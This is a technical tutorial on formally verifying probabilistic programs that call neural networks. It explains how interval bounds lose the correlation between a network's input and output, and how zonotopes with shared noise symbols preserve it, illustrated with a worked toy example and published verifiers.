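# Lost correlations when a probabilistic program reuses a neural network's output

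## Random draws, network calls and sound bounds

A probabilistic program is a computer program that can draw values at random. Its runs may end differently, so people ask questions about all of them together, such as how large a variable can get or how often the program reaches a condition its designers wanted to avoid. Many of these programs now contain neural networks. The program draws a value, passes it to a trained network, and then uses the network's output alongside the original value in arithmetic or in a branch. The two values are correlated because the network computes its output from its input. A verifier, a tool that tries to prove facts about every run, can lose this correlation when the network returns its result. Its later conclusions may then be too weak to be useful, even if the range it found for the output was exactly right.

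The usual definition of a probabilistic program comes from a 2014 paper by Gordon and colleagues, quoted in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018). It describes a program in a normal programming language with two added constructs, one that draws a value from a distribution and one that conditions variables on an observation. Statisticians want these languages for conditioning, which lets them ask which draws could have produced their data. But correlations are lost even without conditioning, in programs that only draw values and compute with them. Van de Meent and colleagues call a language with draws but no conditioning a stochastic simulation language.

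Neural networks fit easily into such programs. *Pyro* (Bingham, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented a language whose programs are Python functions with two extra primitives, one for random draws and one for learnable parameters. In its introductory example, a network receives a data point and returns the centre and spread of a normal distribution, and the program then draws from that distribution.

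*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) verifies a car that has to stay on a straight road in a shifting cross-wind. A network takes the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position, and the surrounding program adds the network's output to the car's sideways velocity. The proof that the car never leaves the road relies on a relation between the network's output and its inputs. For all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The output must therefore be within 1.25 of −9.75 when the current reading is 3.25 and the previous one is −3.25, and within 1.25 of 9.75 when the signs are reversed, so no single range for the output can express the requirement.

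### A small program with known answers

The car is too large to work through by hand. The following program has the same shape and only one random draw:

```
x ~ uniform(-1, 1)
y := f(x)              where f(x) = max(0, x + 0.5) - 0.5
d := y - x
if d > 0.6  then raise an alarm
if d > 0.25 then raise a warning
```

The second line is a network call, a statement y := f(x) in which f is a fixed, trained neural network and x is part of the program's state. The state is the current value of every variable. If the draw gives x = −0.9, the state after the third line is x = −0.9, y = −0.5, d = 0.4. The network here has only one hidden unit, which computes max(0, z) from z = x + 0.5.

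The program's only random draw is x, in its first line. In *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) run a program on a trace, a list that fixes every random draw in advance. The trace then determines the rest of the run. Their language draws only from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] and obtains other distributions by transforming such a draw; x would be 2u − 1 for a uniform u. Computing y adds no randomness, so the value of x determines both y and d.

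When x is at least −0.5, x + 0.5 is not negative, so the maximum leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 0.5 then gives y = x, and d = 0. When x is below −0.5, the maximum is 0, so y = −0.5 and d = −0.5 − x. This difference grows as x falls and reaches 0.5 at x = −1. Over all possible draws, the true range of y is therefore [−0.5, 1] and the true range of d is [0, 0.5].

The draw x is uniform over an interval of length 2, so the probability that it falls in a given stretch of the interval is half the stretch's length. A warning requires −0.5 − x > 0.25, or x < −0.75. That stretch has length 0.25, so the probability of a warning is 0.125. An alarm would require x < −1.1, which is outside the interval.

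| Draw | y | d | Probability of the draw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x < −0.75 | −0.5 | above 0.25, at most 0.5 | 0.125 | warning |
| −0.75 ≤ x < −0.5 | −0.5 | above 0, at most 0.25 | 0.125 | nothing |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | 0.75 | nothing |

The alarm has probability 0 and the warning 0.125. Any method of verification can now be held against these figures.

### What a sound bound promises

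A bound on a value is sound if it contains every value the program can produce, even if it also contains others. For d, the intervals [0, 0.5] and [−3, 3] are both sound, and [0, 0.5] is the tightest possible. The interval [0, 0.4] is not sound, because a draw of x = −0.95 gives d = 0.45. A sound bound on the probability of an event is a pair of numbers with the true probability between them. For the warning, 0.1 and 0.2 form a sound bound, and 0 and 1 form one for any event.

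Tighter bounds on a program's values can give tighter bounds on its probabilities. A verifier that proves d ≤ 0.5 also proves that the alarm has probability 0, but one that proves only d ≤ 0.7 cannot rule out the alarm from that bound. Beutner and colleagues use a more general construction, which divides the space of possible draws into pieces and computes a range of results for each. In a program without conditioning, the lower bound on an event's probability is the total probability of the pieces where the event is certain, and the upper bound is the total for the pieces where it may happen. Wider ranges leave more pieces where the event is possible but not certain, which widens the gap between the two bounds.

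Most people who use probabilistic programs run them many times and count the results instead of computing bounds. This takes little compute and is often accurate, but no finite number of runs gives a guarantee. Beutner and colleagues give the example of a lost pedestrian who starts at an unknown distance of up to 3 km from home and wanders in random steps until arriving, with a step counter showing about 1.1 km. Two standard sampling methods gave plainly different answers about where the walk began. The guaranteed bounds were tight enough to show that the answer from Pyro's implementation of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was wrong, while the other method's answer stayed inside the bounds.

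Some AI safety researchers also want such guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a guarantee such as a sound upper bound on the probability that it violates a safety specification. The guarantee would be relative to a mathematical model of the world, and the paper names probabilistic programs, some of them written by language models or learned from data, as promising forms for that model.

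Researchers have bounded probabilistic programs and neural networks separately. Zaiser (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, computes lower and upper bounds on the distribution of a discrete program, even when its loops have no fixed limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its input is random. Bounding a program that calls a network requires combining both kinds of analysis in a way that respects the dependence between x and y.

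Verifiers settle for bounds that include impossible values mostly for computational reasons. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that no algorithm can decide every property of every program. Even some decidable questions about networks, such as whether small changes to an input can alter a classification, are NP-complete for the common kind of network built from max(0, z) units. Practical verifiers therefore over-approximate. They can fail to prove a true property, but any property they prove does hold. An overly wide bound on d may prevent a proof, but that is safer than an overly narrow bound, which could hide an alarm. Singh and colleagues describe the central problem of designing verifiers as the choice between loose bounds that need little computation and tight bounds that need much more.

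### Pushing a set of states through a program

The standard method for computing sound bounds is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The example program has infinitely many possible states after its first line, one for each x, so no tool can run them all. Abstract interpretation replaces the set of states with a simpler description that covers it, then updates the description one statement at a time, using a rule for each kind of statement. A rule is sound if the description it produces covers every state that the statement could produce from any state the previous description covered. A chain of sound rules is also sound, so the verifier never has to analyze the whole program at once.

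The simplest description in common use is the box, which keeps only one interval for each variable. Singh and colleagues give an example with two variables and just two possible states, (0, 1) and (3, −9). The smallest box containing both states lets the first variable range over [0, 3] and the second over [−9, 1], so it also covers (1, 0) and infinitely many other states that never occur. They also warn that applying the best possible rule for each of two statements in turn need not give the best possible result for the pair.

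A neural network suits this treatment because its code has no branches to other parts of the program and usually no loops. The ReLU networks considered here alternate two operations. An affine step computes a sum of its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and adds a constant. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then computes max(0, z) from each result z, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. As a program, such a network is a long list of assignments of these two forms.

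### Interval arithmetic and the ReLU

Interval arithmetic supplies the rules for boxes. It is older than program analysis, and scientists have long used it to track how measurement errors accumulate; Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, dates its first uses on neural networks to 2018. The principle is to replace each operation on numbers with an operation on intervals that returns the smallest and the largest result obtainable from any choice of values within the input intervals. Adding the intervals [p, q] and [r, s] therefore gives [p + r, q + s], while subtracting the second from the first gives [p − s, q − r]. In subtraction the smallest result pairs the smallest first value with the largest second value, hence the crossing over. For a weighted sum the rule multiplies each interval by its weight, swaps the ends if the weight is negative, and adds. Albarghouthi's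 example is 3x + 2y with x in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30], which yields [3·5 + 2·20, 3·10 + 2·30] = [55, 90]. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Applied to the network in the example, the rules give:

- x lies in [−1, 1], from the draw;
- z = x + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5];
- max(0, z) lies in [0, 1.5];
- y = max(0, z) − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1].

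This is the true range of y, with nothing added.

The interval for z also determines how a verifier can treat the unit. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, call a ReLU unstable if the lower bound l on its input is negative and the upper bound u is positive, and stable otherwise. A stable unit computes max(0, z) = z if its input is never negative, and 0 if its input is never positive. In both cases its graph is a straight line over all the inputs under analysis, so a verifier can substitute that line with no loss. An unstable unit bends between l and u, so no single line reproduces it.

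The unit in the example is unstable because l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. Stability depends on the range of x as well as on the network. If the program had drawn x from [0, 1], z would lie in [0.5, 1.5], the unit would be stable, and a verifier could replace the whole call with y = x. Stability also depends on the verifier's computed bounds, which may be wider than the true range of z. In a deep network, interval bounds tend to widen from layer to layer, so some units count as unstable even though their inputs never change sign. LeCates and Wu therefore run interval arithmetic through the network first and then tighten the bounds with a more precise method, which leaves fewer units to approximate.

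Luna, the verifier that LeCates and Wu built, and the other leading network verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, so their bounds are sound only up to rounding error. The hand calculations for the example use exact arithmetic and have no rounding error.

At the network call, the interval rules give the tightest possible range for y, [−0.5, 1], even though the network has an unstable unit. On the next line, d := y − x, the same rules give a range for d so wide that the impossible alarm appears possible.

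## Why an interval for the output loses its link to the input

Any number minus itself is 0, but interval arithmetic does not give this result. If x lies in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives x − x the range [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The rule allows every pairing of values from its two intervals because the intervals do not indicate that they describe the same x. It therefore includes 0 − 1, although x cannot be both 0 and 1 in the same run.

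Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic treats two uses of the same quantity as unrelated, so it overestimates the range of the result. The problem belongs to interval analysis, which Ramon Moore conceived in 1958, according to the memorial article *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)*. Dawood and Dawood (2019), in *A Logical Formalization of the Notion of Interval Dependency*, date the term "interval arithmetic" to the 1950s, when Moore, Paul Dwyer and others made it popular, though people had calculated with intervals earlier.

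How much the interval rules overestimate a range depends on how the expression is written. For X = [−1, 1], PyUncertainNumber's software tutorial *Interval dependency* gets [−1, 1] for X · X but [0, 1] for X². Csendes (2024), in *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, gives the example x² − x over [0, 1]. Intervals yield [−1, 1], eight times as wide as the true range, [−0.25, 0]. Rewriting the function as (x − 0.5)² − 0.25 removes the error because x then occurs only once. The interval for x − 0.5 is [−0.5, 0.5], squaring it gives [0, 0.25], and subtracting 0.25 gives [−0.25, 0].

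### The range of d in the example

In the line d := y − x, x occurs twice, once openly and once inside y. After the network call the box holds x in [−1, 1] and y in [−0.5, 1], and the subtraction rule gives

d in [−0.5 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−1.5, 2].

The true range is [0, 0.5], so the computed interval is seven times as wide as it should be. The computed upper end, 2, comes from combining y = 1 with x = −1, but the network returns −0.5 for that input. The lower end comes from combining y = −0.5 with x = 1, where the network returns 1.

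The interval [−1.5, 2] contains values on both sides of the alarm threshold, 0.6, so the verifier can neither rule out the alarm nor prove that it is certain. It can only bound the alarm's probability by [0, 1], although the true probability is 0. The bound for the warning is also [0, 1]. This analysis could not have ruled out the alarm even with a threshold of 1.9, nearly four times the largest difference the program can produce.

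On a graph of y against x, the states that the program can reach form a bent line that runs flat from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.5, −0.5) and then rises to (1, 1). The box is the smallest rectangle that contains this line. It has an area of 3, while the line has no area, so almost every state in the box is unreachable. The error comes from describing x and y by a box rather than from the two interval rules. No smaller box would be sound, and every value in [−1.5, 2] is the difference of some pair in the box.

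A box places no constraint on how x and y combine, so its answer, [0, 1], is sound but uninformative. Treating x and y as statistically independent would be a much stronger assumption, and here a false one. If y kept its true distribution but were independent of x, the alarm would go off with probability 0.245.

For a network this small, algebra solves the problem. With z = x + 0.5, the difference is y − x = max(0, z) − z = max(0, −z) = max(0, −x − 0.5). Because x now occurs only once, interval arithmetic gives the exact range: −x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so the maximum lies in [0, 0.5]. But this simplification requires the network's formula and the program's arithmetic to be in one expression, and it depends on a lucky cancellation that isn't available in a network with thousands of units.

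### Loss inside the network and loss at the return

A verifier can lose precision inside the network, when it computes too wide a range for y, or afterwards, when it passes y back to the program as a range without its relation to x. The network in the example has a single path from input to output, so x appears only once in the formula for y and the interval for y is exact. The whole error in d therefore comes from passing y back to the program as an interval.

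Larger networks usually have both problems. Csendes describes a network with two hidden units that each compute max(0, x), and an output unit that subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. For x in [0, 1], the network computes x − x, but the interval rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Csendes shows that intervals give the exact output range if, for each input, all the weights applied to it on the way to the output have the same sign. He adds that full-size networks can hardly meet such conditions.

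Research on network verification has made this loss much smaller inside the network, often with little extra computing time. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured the loss on six published networks with three to six layers. When the input intervals were 0.02 wide, plain interval arithmetic produced output intervals about 210 wide on average. A symbolic method, which records how each unit depends on earlier quantities, reduced the average to 0.41. On the network with the most units, which had four layers of 1,024, the width fell from 1,088.51 to 1.20, while CPU time rose only from 0.058 to 0.092 seconds.

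None of this can make the subtraction rule return an interval for d narrower than [−1.5, 2], because any sound interval for y must contain its true range, [−0.5, 1]. If a crude network verifier had reported y in [−1, 1.5], the rule would have returned [−2, 2.5], and a perfect verifier would improve that by 0.5 at each end. No tool that reports only the range of the output, however precisely, can remove the remaining error.

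Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, found the same pattern in systems where a network controls a physical process, such as a docking spacecraft or a car following another. They paired α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, with Flow*, a tool that bounds the motion of physical systems. α,β-CROWN tracks dependence inside the network and computes fairly tight ranges, but in this pairing it passed only the ranges to Flow*. The pair left 27 of the 29 tasks in the main comparison undecided. POLAR-Express, which describes the network's output by a polynomial in the system's starting state plus an error interval, decided all 29. On the car-following task, the pair ran for 1,806 seconds without a verdict, while POLAR-Express took under 3.

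The comparison does not isolate the effect of losing the correlation when the network returns its output. Some tasks run for up to 150 control steps, so errors also build up from one network call to the next, and Wang and colleagues assembled the pair that performed worse themselves, as a baseline for their own tool. However, the results of a third tool, CORA, support the same conclusion. CORA describes states by sets that can record how variables vary together, and it decided most of the tasks, although Wang and colleagues found its results unsound on two benchmarks.

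### The steps of a network call

The link between x and y breaks at one step in the exchange between the program verifier and the network verifier. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) defines this exchange precisely as a transfer function, the rule by which abstract interpretation handles one kind of statement. The paper combines an existing program analyser, Crab, with an existing network analyser, either ERAN or DeepSymbol. Each analyser has its own domain, which is a way of describing sets of states, such as boxes. If the description before the call is empty, no run reaches the call and the result is empty too. Otherwise the rule has six steps, which the table applies to the example with boxes as the program's domain.

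| Step | Result in the example | Link between input and output |
|---|---|---|
| Project the state onto the network's inputs | x in [−1, 1] | Does not exist yet |
| Convert this to the network analyser's domain | x in [−1, 1] | Does not exist yet |
| Analyse the network | y in [−0.5, 1] | Can form here, if the analyser relates y to x |
| Convert the result back to the program's domain | x in [−1, 1], y in [−0.5, 1] | Vanishes here, because a box cannot express it |
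| Forget the old value of y in the original state | x in [−1, 1], y arbitrary | Unaffected: only facts about the old y disappear |
| Intersect the last two descriptions | x in [−1, 1], y in [−0.5, 1] | Survives only if the conversion back kept it |

To be sound, the verifier must discard the old value of y. Suppose y was 7 before the call. If the verifier kept that fact and intersected it with the new bound, y in [−0.5, 1], no state would satisfy both, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the program never gets past the call.

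Projection need not lose the output's link to variables that the network doesn't read. Suppose the program holds a variable w = 2x, where x is an input to the network and w is not. The projection leaves w out, but the original description still contains it, and the final intersection brings it back. If the program's domain is relational, meaning that it can record constraints linking several variables, and the network analyser returns the constraint y ≤ x + 0.5, then the intersection also yields y ≤ w/2 + 0.5. This works only if the returned description relates y to x. If the network analyser returns only an interval for y, the intersection cannot link y to w, even when the program analyser tracks relations well.

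In the example, y ≤ x + 0.5 holds for every draw, which would be enough to prove d ≤ 0.5 and rule out the alarm. A network analyser might well find this constraint, but a box cannot represent it, so the conversion back to a box loses it.

Christakis and colleagues require both conversions to be sound, but warn that they can still cause "a fatal loss of precision". Their example concerns the shape of the output set rather than its link to the input. A network picks a vehicle's next move, numbered 0 to 7, and the analysis finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. A domain with one interval per variable has to return [1, 7], which adds the five moves in between. This happened in their experiments, and the result was too imprecise to prove safety. They therefore chose a program domain called Boxes, which can represent a union of boxes and so keep 1 and 7 without the moves between them.

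### A case where intervals were enough

The experiments used Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal without hitting an obstacle. The controller is about 400 lines of C. At every step it passes the vehicle's position, its velocity and its distances to goals and obstacles to a network with 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 units in each hidden layer. The network scores the possible accelerations, the controller normally applies the one with the highest score, and the loop repeats for up to 50 steps. The 26 variants differ in the map, how well the network was trained and the kind of noise. In some, the controller also looks ahead for crashes before each move, calling the network up to three more times.

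The noise makes the task harder because the program can run in many ways from the same start. With environment noise, the controller may ignore the network and set the acceleration to zero, except within three cells of an obstacle. With network noise, it may apply any acceleration whose score could exceed 0.25. The table gives the number of start cells from which the combined analysis proved that the vehicle always reaches the goal, with well-trained networks and no lookahead.

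| Map | DeepSymbol, environment noise | ERAN, environment noise | DeepSymbol, network noise | ERAN, network noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (12 × 35) | 216 | 214 | 170 | 181 |
| Big (30 × 33) | 455 | 459 | 109 | 131 |
| Ring (45 × 50) | 499 | 485 | 195 | 203 |

The small map has 233 possible start cells, so the analysis succeeded from about 93 percent of them under environment noise. Christakis and colleagues also ran Crab under environment noise without a network analyser, letting the network's output take any value. Crab then proved nothing from any start cell on any map. Replacing Boxes with Polyhedra, a relational domain that records linear inequalities between variables, made no difference, because an arbitrary output has no relations for the domain to keep.

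The loss inside the network mattered somewhat. The two network analysers performed almost equally under environment noise, but ERAN proved more start cells on all three maps under network noise. This is probably because network noise makes the verdict depend on the computed upper bound of each score, so a tighter bound excludes more accelerations.

In all of these runs, the network analysis produced intervals, an interface layer translated them into a set of possible accelerations, and Crab continued from that set without any relation between the network's input and output. The proofs still succeeded because Christakis and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each start cell. The vehicle's state at the first call is therefore a single known point, and a box around a single point loses no information. In the example program, if x is exactly −0.9, then y is exactly −0.5, and the subtraction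 rule gives exactly d = 0.4.

After a few noisy steps the vehicle can be in many different states, and one box around all of them would be useless. A union of boxes can keep them separate, for example by representing the vehicle as either at one position with acceleration 1 or at another with acceleration 7. This preserves a link between position and acceleration, even though each box on its own records none. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) uses a related description, a finite collection of conditions, each paired with a box. Here too, shared conditions preserve some of the correlations between components, but intervals alone cannot represent all of them.

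The small number of possible actions keeps such a union manageable. The program never uses the network's scores in later arithmetic, only the acceleration that the network chooses from a few options. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) relies on the same property. It divides the state space into small cells and lists, for each cell, the actions that the network could choose somewhere in it. It then assumes that any listed action can follow from any point in the cell, which loses the link between state and action within each cell but preserves it across cells.

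With this approach, each start cell on Racetrack took about 8 to 19 minutes on average in the runs shown in the table, and each proof covers only one start cell. Christakis and colleagues did not run a version with a relational return, so their results show that intervals can be enough, but not how many more start cells they would have proved by keeping the link between output and input.

A union of boxes helps much less in the example program. The input can be any number between −1 and 1, and y rises with x for three quarters of the draws. No finite union of boxes covers a sloping line exactly, because any box that contains a stretch of the line also contains points on either side of it. Smaller boxes reduce the error, but a network with many inputs may need very many of them. To prove d ≤ 0.5 without dividing up the input, the verifier has to return a description of x and y that relates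 the two.

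## Zonotopes: input and output share noise symbols

A zonotope represents both x and y using the same unknown numbers, which keeps them related. If x is e1 and y contains 0.75·e1, most of the e1 cancels in y − x. In the example, this cancellation rules out the alarm, which no interval for y could do.

### Affine forms

The method comes from computer graphics. Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, wanted guaranteed bounds for tasks such as ray tracing, where long chains of interval operations often gave ranges too wide to use. They replaced each interval with an affine form, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

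x = a0 + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + … + an·en

The weights a1 to an are fixed numbers. Each noise symbol is an unknown number between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty, such as an input or an approximation made during the analysis. Quantities that contain the same symbol vary together.

The affine form of an interval is its midpoint plus half its width times a new noise symbol, so [4, 6] becomes 5 + e1. The range of an affine form is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Comba and Stolfi warn that replacing two forms with their intervals discards the dependence between them, even though the ranges stay the same. A network verifier that returns a box causes the same loss.

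A collection of affine forms, one for each variable, describes a zonotope, which is the set of all combinations of values the forms produce as the symbols range over [−1, 1]. For two variables it is a polygon, symmetric about its centre, with at most two sides for each symbol. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, state that the method is sound if, at every step, a single choice of values for the symbols makes every form equal to the true value of its variable. The forms for x, y and d must therefore all use the same value of e1.

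Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot brought affine forms into abstract interpretation in the 2000s, and an early version of their domain runs in FLUCTUAT, an industrial program analyser. With Khalil Ghorbal, they also built Taylor1+, a zonotope domain for an open-source library. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) credits the zonotope domain to 2009 work by Ghorbal and colleagues.

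### Exact sums and an approximate ReLU

A verifier can add or subtract two affine forms exactly by adding or subtracting their constants and the weights of each symbol. For example, if x = 5 + e1, then x − x = (5 − 5) + (1 − 1)·e1 = 0, whereas interval arithmetic would give [−2, 2]. Multiplying by a fixed number or adding a constant is also exact. An affine step in a network consists entirely of these operations, so it turns one zonotope into another with no error.

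The ReLU needs an approximation if its input z can have either sign. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The verifier chooses a line of slope λ, between 0 and 1, and measures how far max(0, z) rises above λz. The gap is 0 at z = 0 and grows in both directions, reaching −λl at the left end and (1 − λ)u at the right end. The whole graph therefore lies between the line λz and a parallel line higher by h, where h is the larger of these two gaps. Increasing λ widens the gap on the left and narrows the one on the right, so h is smallest when they are equal:

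−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l) and h = −ul/(u − l)

The centre of the strip is λz + h/2, and a new noise symbol covers the distance h/2 on either side. Writing μ for h/2, the rule is

max(0, z) = λz + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

This is the rule in DeepZ, a network verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). They derived it by minimising the area of the parallelogram that encloses the graph, which is equivalent to minimising h because the area is h times the fixed width u − l. A stable unit needs no new symbol.

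AI2, an earlier verifier, also used zonotopes, but its ReLU rule was slower and less precise than DeepZ's. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved for 97 percent of the test images that small changes to the pixels could not alter the classification, taking 133 seconds on average. DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding. This is awkward for affine forms because rounding a coefficient either up or down slightly changes the relation between variables. Comba and Stolfi put the rounding error into an extra term with its own symbol, while DeepZ replaces each coefficient with a narrow interval.

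Every unstable unit adds a noise symbol, so DeepZ slows down as the input range widens and more units become unstable. Long computations accumulate enough symbols to slow the analysis substantially, so verifiers limit their number with order reduction, which soundly replaces many symbols with fewer.

### The range of d with a shared symbol

In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so its affine form is simply e1. The hidden unit's input is z = 0.5 + e1, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The rule gives λ = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and μ = 0.75/4 = 0.1875, and the calculation continues:

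- max(0, z) = 0.75·(0.5 + e1) + 0.1875 + 0.1875·e2 = 0.5625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.1875·e2
- y = max(0, z) − 0.5 = 0.0625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.1875·e2
- d = y − x = 0.0625 − 0.25·e1 + 0.1875·e2

The weights in d add up to 0.4375, so d lies in [−0.375, 0.5]. The alarm needs d > 0.6, so it cannot go off. The range is 0.875 wide, compared with 3.5 for the box and 0.5 for the true range. It still contains values on both sides of 0.25, so it doesn't determine whether the warning goes off.

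The forms cover the real run with x = −0.9. In that run e1 = −0.9, and the network's output of −0.5 requires e2 = 0.6. With these values, the form for d gives the correct value, 0.4. In the real program x determines e2 completely, but the forms record only that e2 is between −1 and 1. They therefore also allow e1 = 1 with e2 = −1, which means x = 1 and y = 0.625. The network never returns 0.625 for that input, yet this impossible state produces the lower end of the range, −0.375. The symbol e2 also has no probability distribution of its own, so a verifier cannot assume that it is uniform or independent of x.

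The form for y on its own has the range [−0.875, 1], which is wider than the exact interval [−0.5, 1] that plain interval arithmetic gives. Someone comparing the two methods by their bounds on the network's output would choose intervals and then be unable to rule out the alarm.

Other slopes make the contrast sharper. Any slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a sound rule if the strip is high enough, and the table compares three values of λ.

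| Slope λ | Form for y | Range of y | Range of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 + 0.75·e2 | [−0.5, 1] | [−1.5, 2] |
| 0.75 (DeepZ) | 0.0625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.1875·e2 | [−0.875, 1] | [−0.375, 0.5] |
| 1 | 0.25 + e1 + 0.25·e2 | [−1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| True range | | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

The slope that gives the narrowest range for y gives the widest range for d, and vice versa. A slope of 0 drops e1 from y, which reproduces the box. A slope of 1 keeps all of e1, so x cancels completely in the subtraction and the range of d is exact.

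But a slope of 1 is best only because this program subtracts x from y. If it added them, a slope of 0 would give the exact range, [−1.5, 2], and a slope of 1 would give [−2, 2.5]. The best slope inside the network therefore depends on code that runs after the call, which a separate network verifier does not analyze. Goubault and Putot point out in the lecture *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks* that two zonotopes with different slopes are generally not comparable, since neither contains the other. Even the box is not strictly worse than the others. DeepZ's choice of the slope that minimizes area is a reasonable compromise when the later code is unknown.

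A verifier can also keep extra facts next to the zonotope. The one that takes the least computation is the interval [−0.5, 1] for y, which is sound and restores the exact range of y without affecting d. A constrained zonotope adds linear inequalities on the noise symbols. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, add two for each unstable ReLU, requiring its output to be at least 0 and at least z. In the example, max(0, z) − z is equal to d, so the second inequality means d ≥ 0. With both inequalities the ranges of y and d are exact, but finding a range now requires solving a linear program instead of adding up weights.

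### Multiplying two forms

Programs also multiply a network's output by other variables, and the product of two affine forms contains products of symbols, which an affine form cannot express. Let x0 and y0 be the constants of two forms, and xi and yi their weights on the symbol ei. Comba and Stolfi keep the affine part of the product and cover the rest with a new symbol:

x·y = x0·y0 + (x0·y1 + y0·x1)·e1 + … + (x0·yn + y0·xn)·en + r·s·e_new

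Here r is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in x, and s is the same sum for y. The added error, r·s, is a quick estimate that can be up to twice as wide as necessary.

Comba and Stolfi illustrate interval overestimation with x(10 − x) for x between 4 and 6. The true range is [24, 25], but interval arithmetic gives [16, 36]. In affine form, x is 5 + e1 and 10 − x is 5 − e1. When these are multiplied, the e1 terms cancel and a new noise symbol e2, with coefficient 1, bounds the quadratic term. The result is 25 + e2, or [24, 26].

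The remaining excess comes from treating e1·e1 as if it could be negative. It is a square and lies between 0 and 1, so 0.5 plus or minus 0.5 covers it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses a rule that accounts for this. For every symbol that occurs in both forms, the rule moves half of xi·yi into the constant and leaves the other half as error. The product then becomes 24.5 + 0.5·e2, whose range is exactly [24, 25].

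The tighter rule also helps if the example program computes x·y, whose true range is [0, 1]. The simple rule gives 0.0625·e1 + 0.9375·e3, whose range is [−1, 1], the same as interval arithmetic. Trapiello and colleagues' rule gives 0.375 + 0.0625·e1 + 0.5625·e3, whose range is [−0.25, 1]. Even with the shared symbol kept, a crude rule for the next operation can therefore lose everything that the symbol preserved.

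The product's error shrinks quickly as the inputs narrow, because r and s both shrink. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that intervals lack this property. For x(10 − x), the interval result is 5 times as wide as the true range over both [3, 5] and [3.9, 4.1]. The simple affine rule gives a result 1.5 times as wide as the true range over [3, 5] and 1.05 times as wide over [3.9, 4.1].

### Keeping the same symbols across the call

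The cancellation depends on the program verifier and the network verifier using the same names for the same symbols. If the network verifier receives x = e1 and returns the correct zonotope for y with new names, as 0.0625 + 0.75·e3 + 0.1875·e4, the range of y is unchanged, but nothing cancels when x is subtracted. Then d becomes 0.0625 − e1 + 0.75·e3 + 0.1875·e4, and its range of [−1.875, 2] is even wider than the box's [−1.5, 2].

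Trapiello and colleagues formally distinguish a symbolic zonotope from its set of values. A symbolic zonotope is an expression containing named symbols, such as c + 2·s1. Its set of values is all the values the expression takes as the symbols range over [−1, 1]. The expression s1 − s1 is 0, but subtracting the set of values of s1, which is [−1, 1], from itself gives [−2, 2]. Two symbolic zonotopes with the same set of values can therefore give different results in the next line of the program.

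A computer stores a symbolic zonotope as a list of constants, a table of weights, and a list of identifiers that link each column of the table to its symbol. To add two zonotopes, the verifier matches their columns by identifier and fills in a weight of 0 where a symbol is missing. The program and network verifiers must both get new identifiers from a shared service that never issues the same one twice.

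Trapiello and colleagues work through one step of a controlled system in which the next state is sin(x) − u + 0.1w. Here x starts in [0, 1], u is the output of a network that reads x, and w is an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1. The affine forms are:

- x = 0.5 + 0.5·s1
- u = 0.1 + 0.2·s1 − 0.1·s2
- sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42·s1 + 0.03·s4
- w = s5

The next state is then 0.35 + 0.22·s1 + 0.1·s2 + 0.03·s4 + 0.1·s5, which lies in [−0.1, 0.8]. If the network had returned only the range of u, [−0.2, 0.4], the same step would have given [−0.5, 1.2], almost twice as wide. The difference comes entirely from s1, which appears in both the sine and the network's output.

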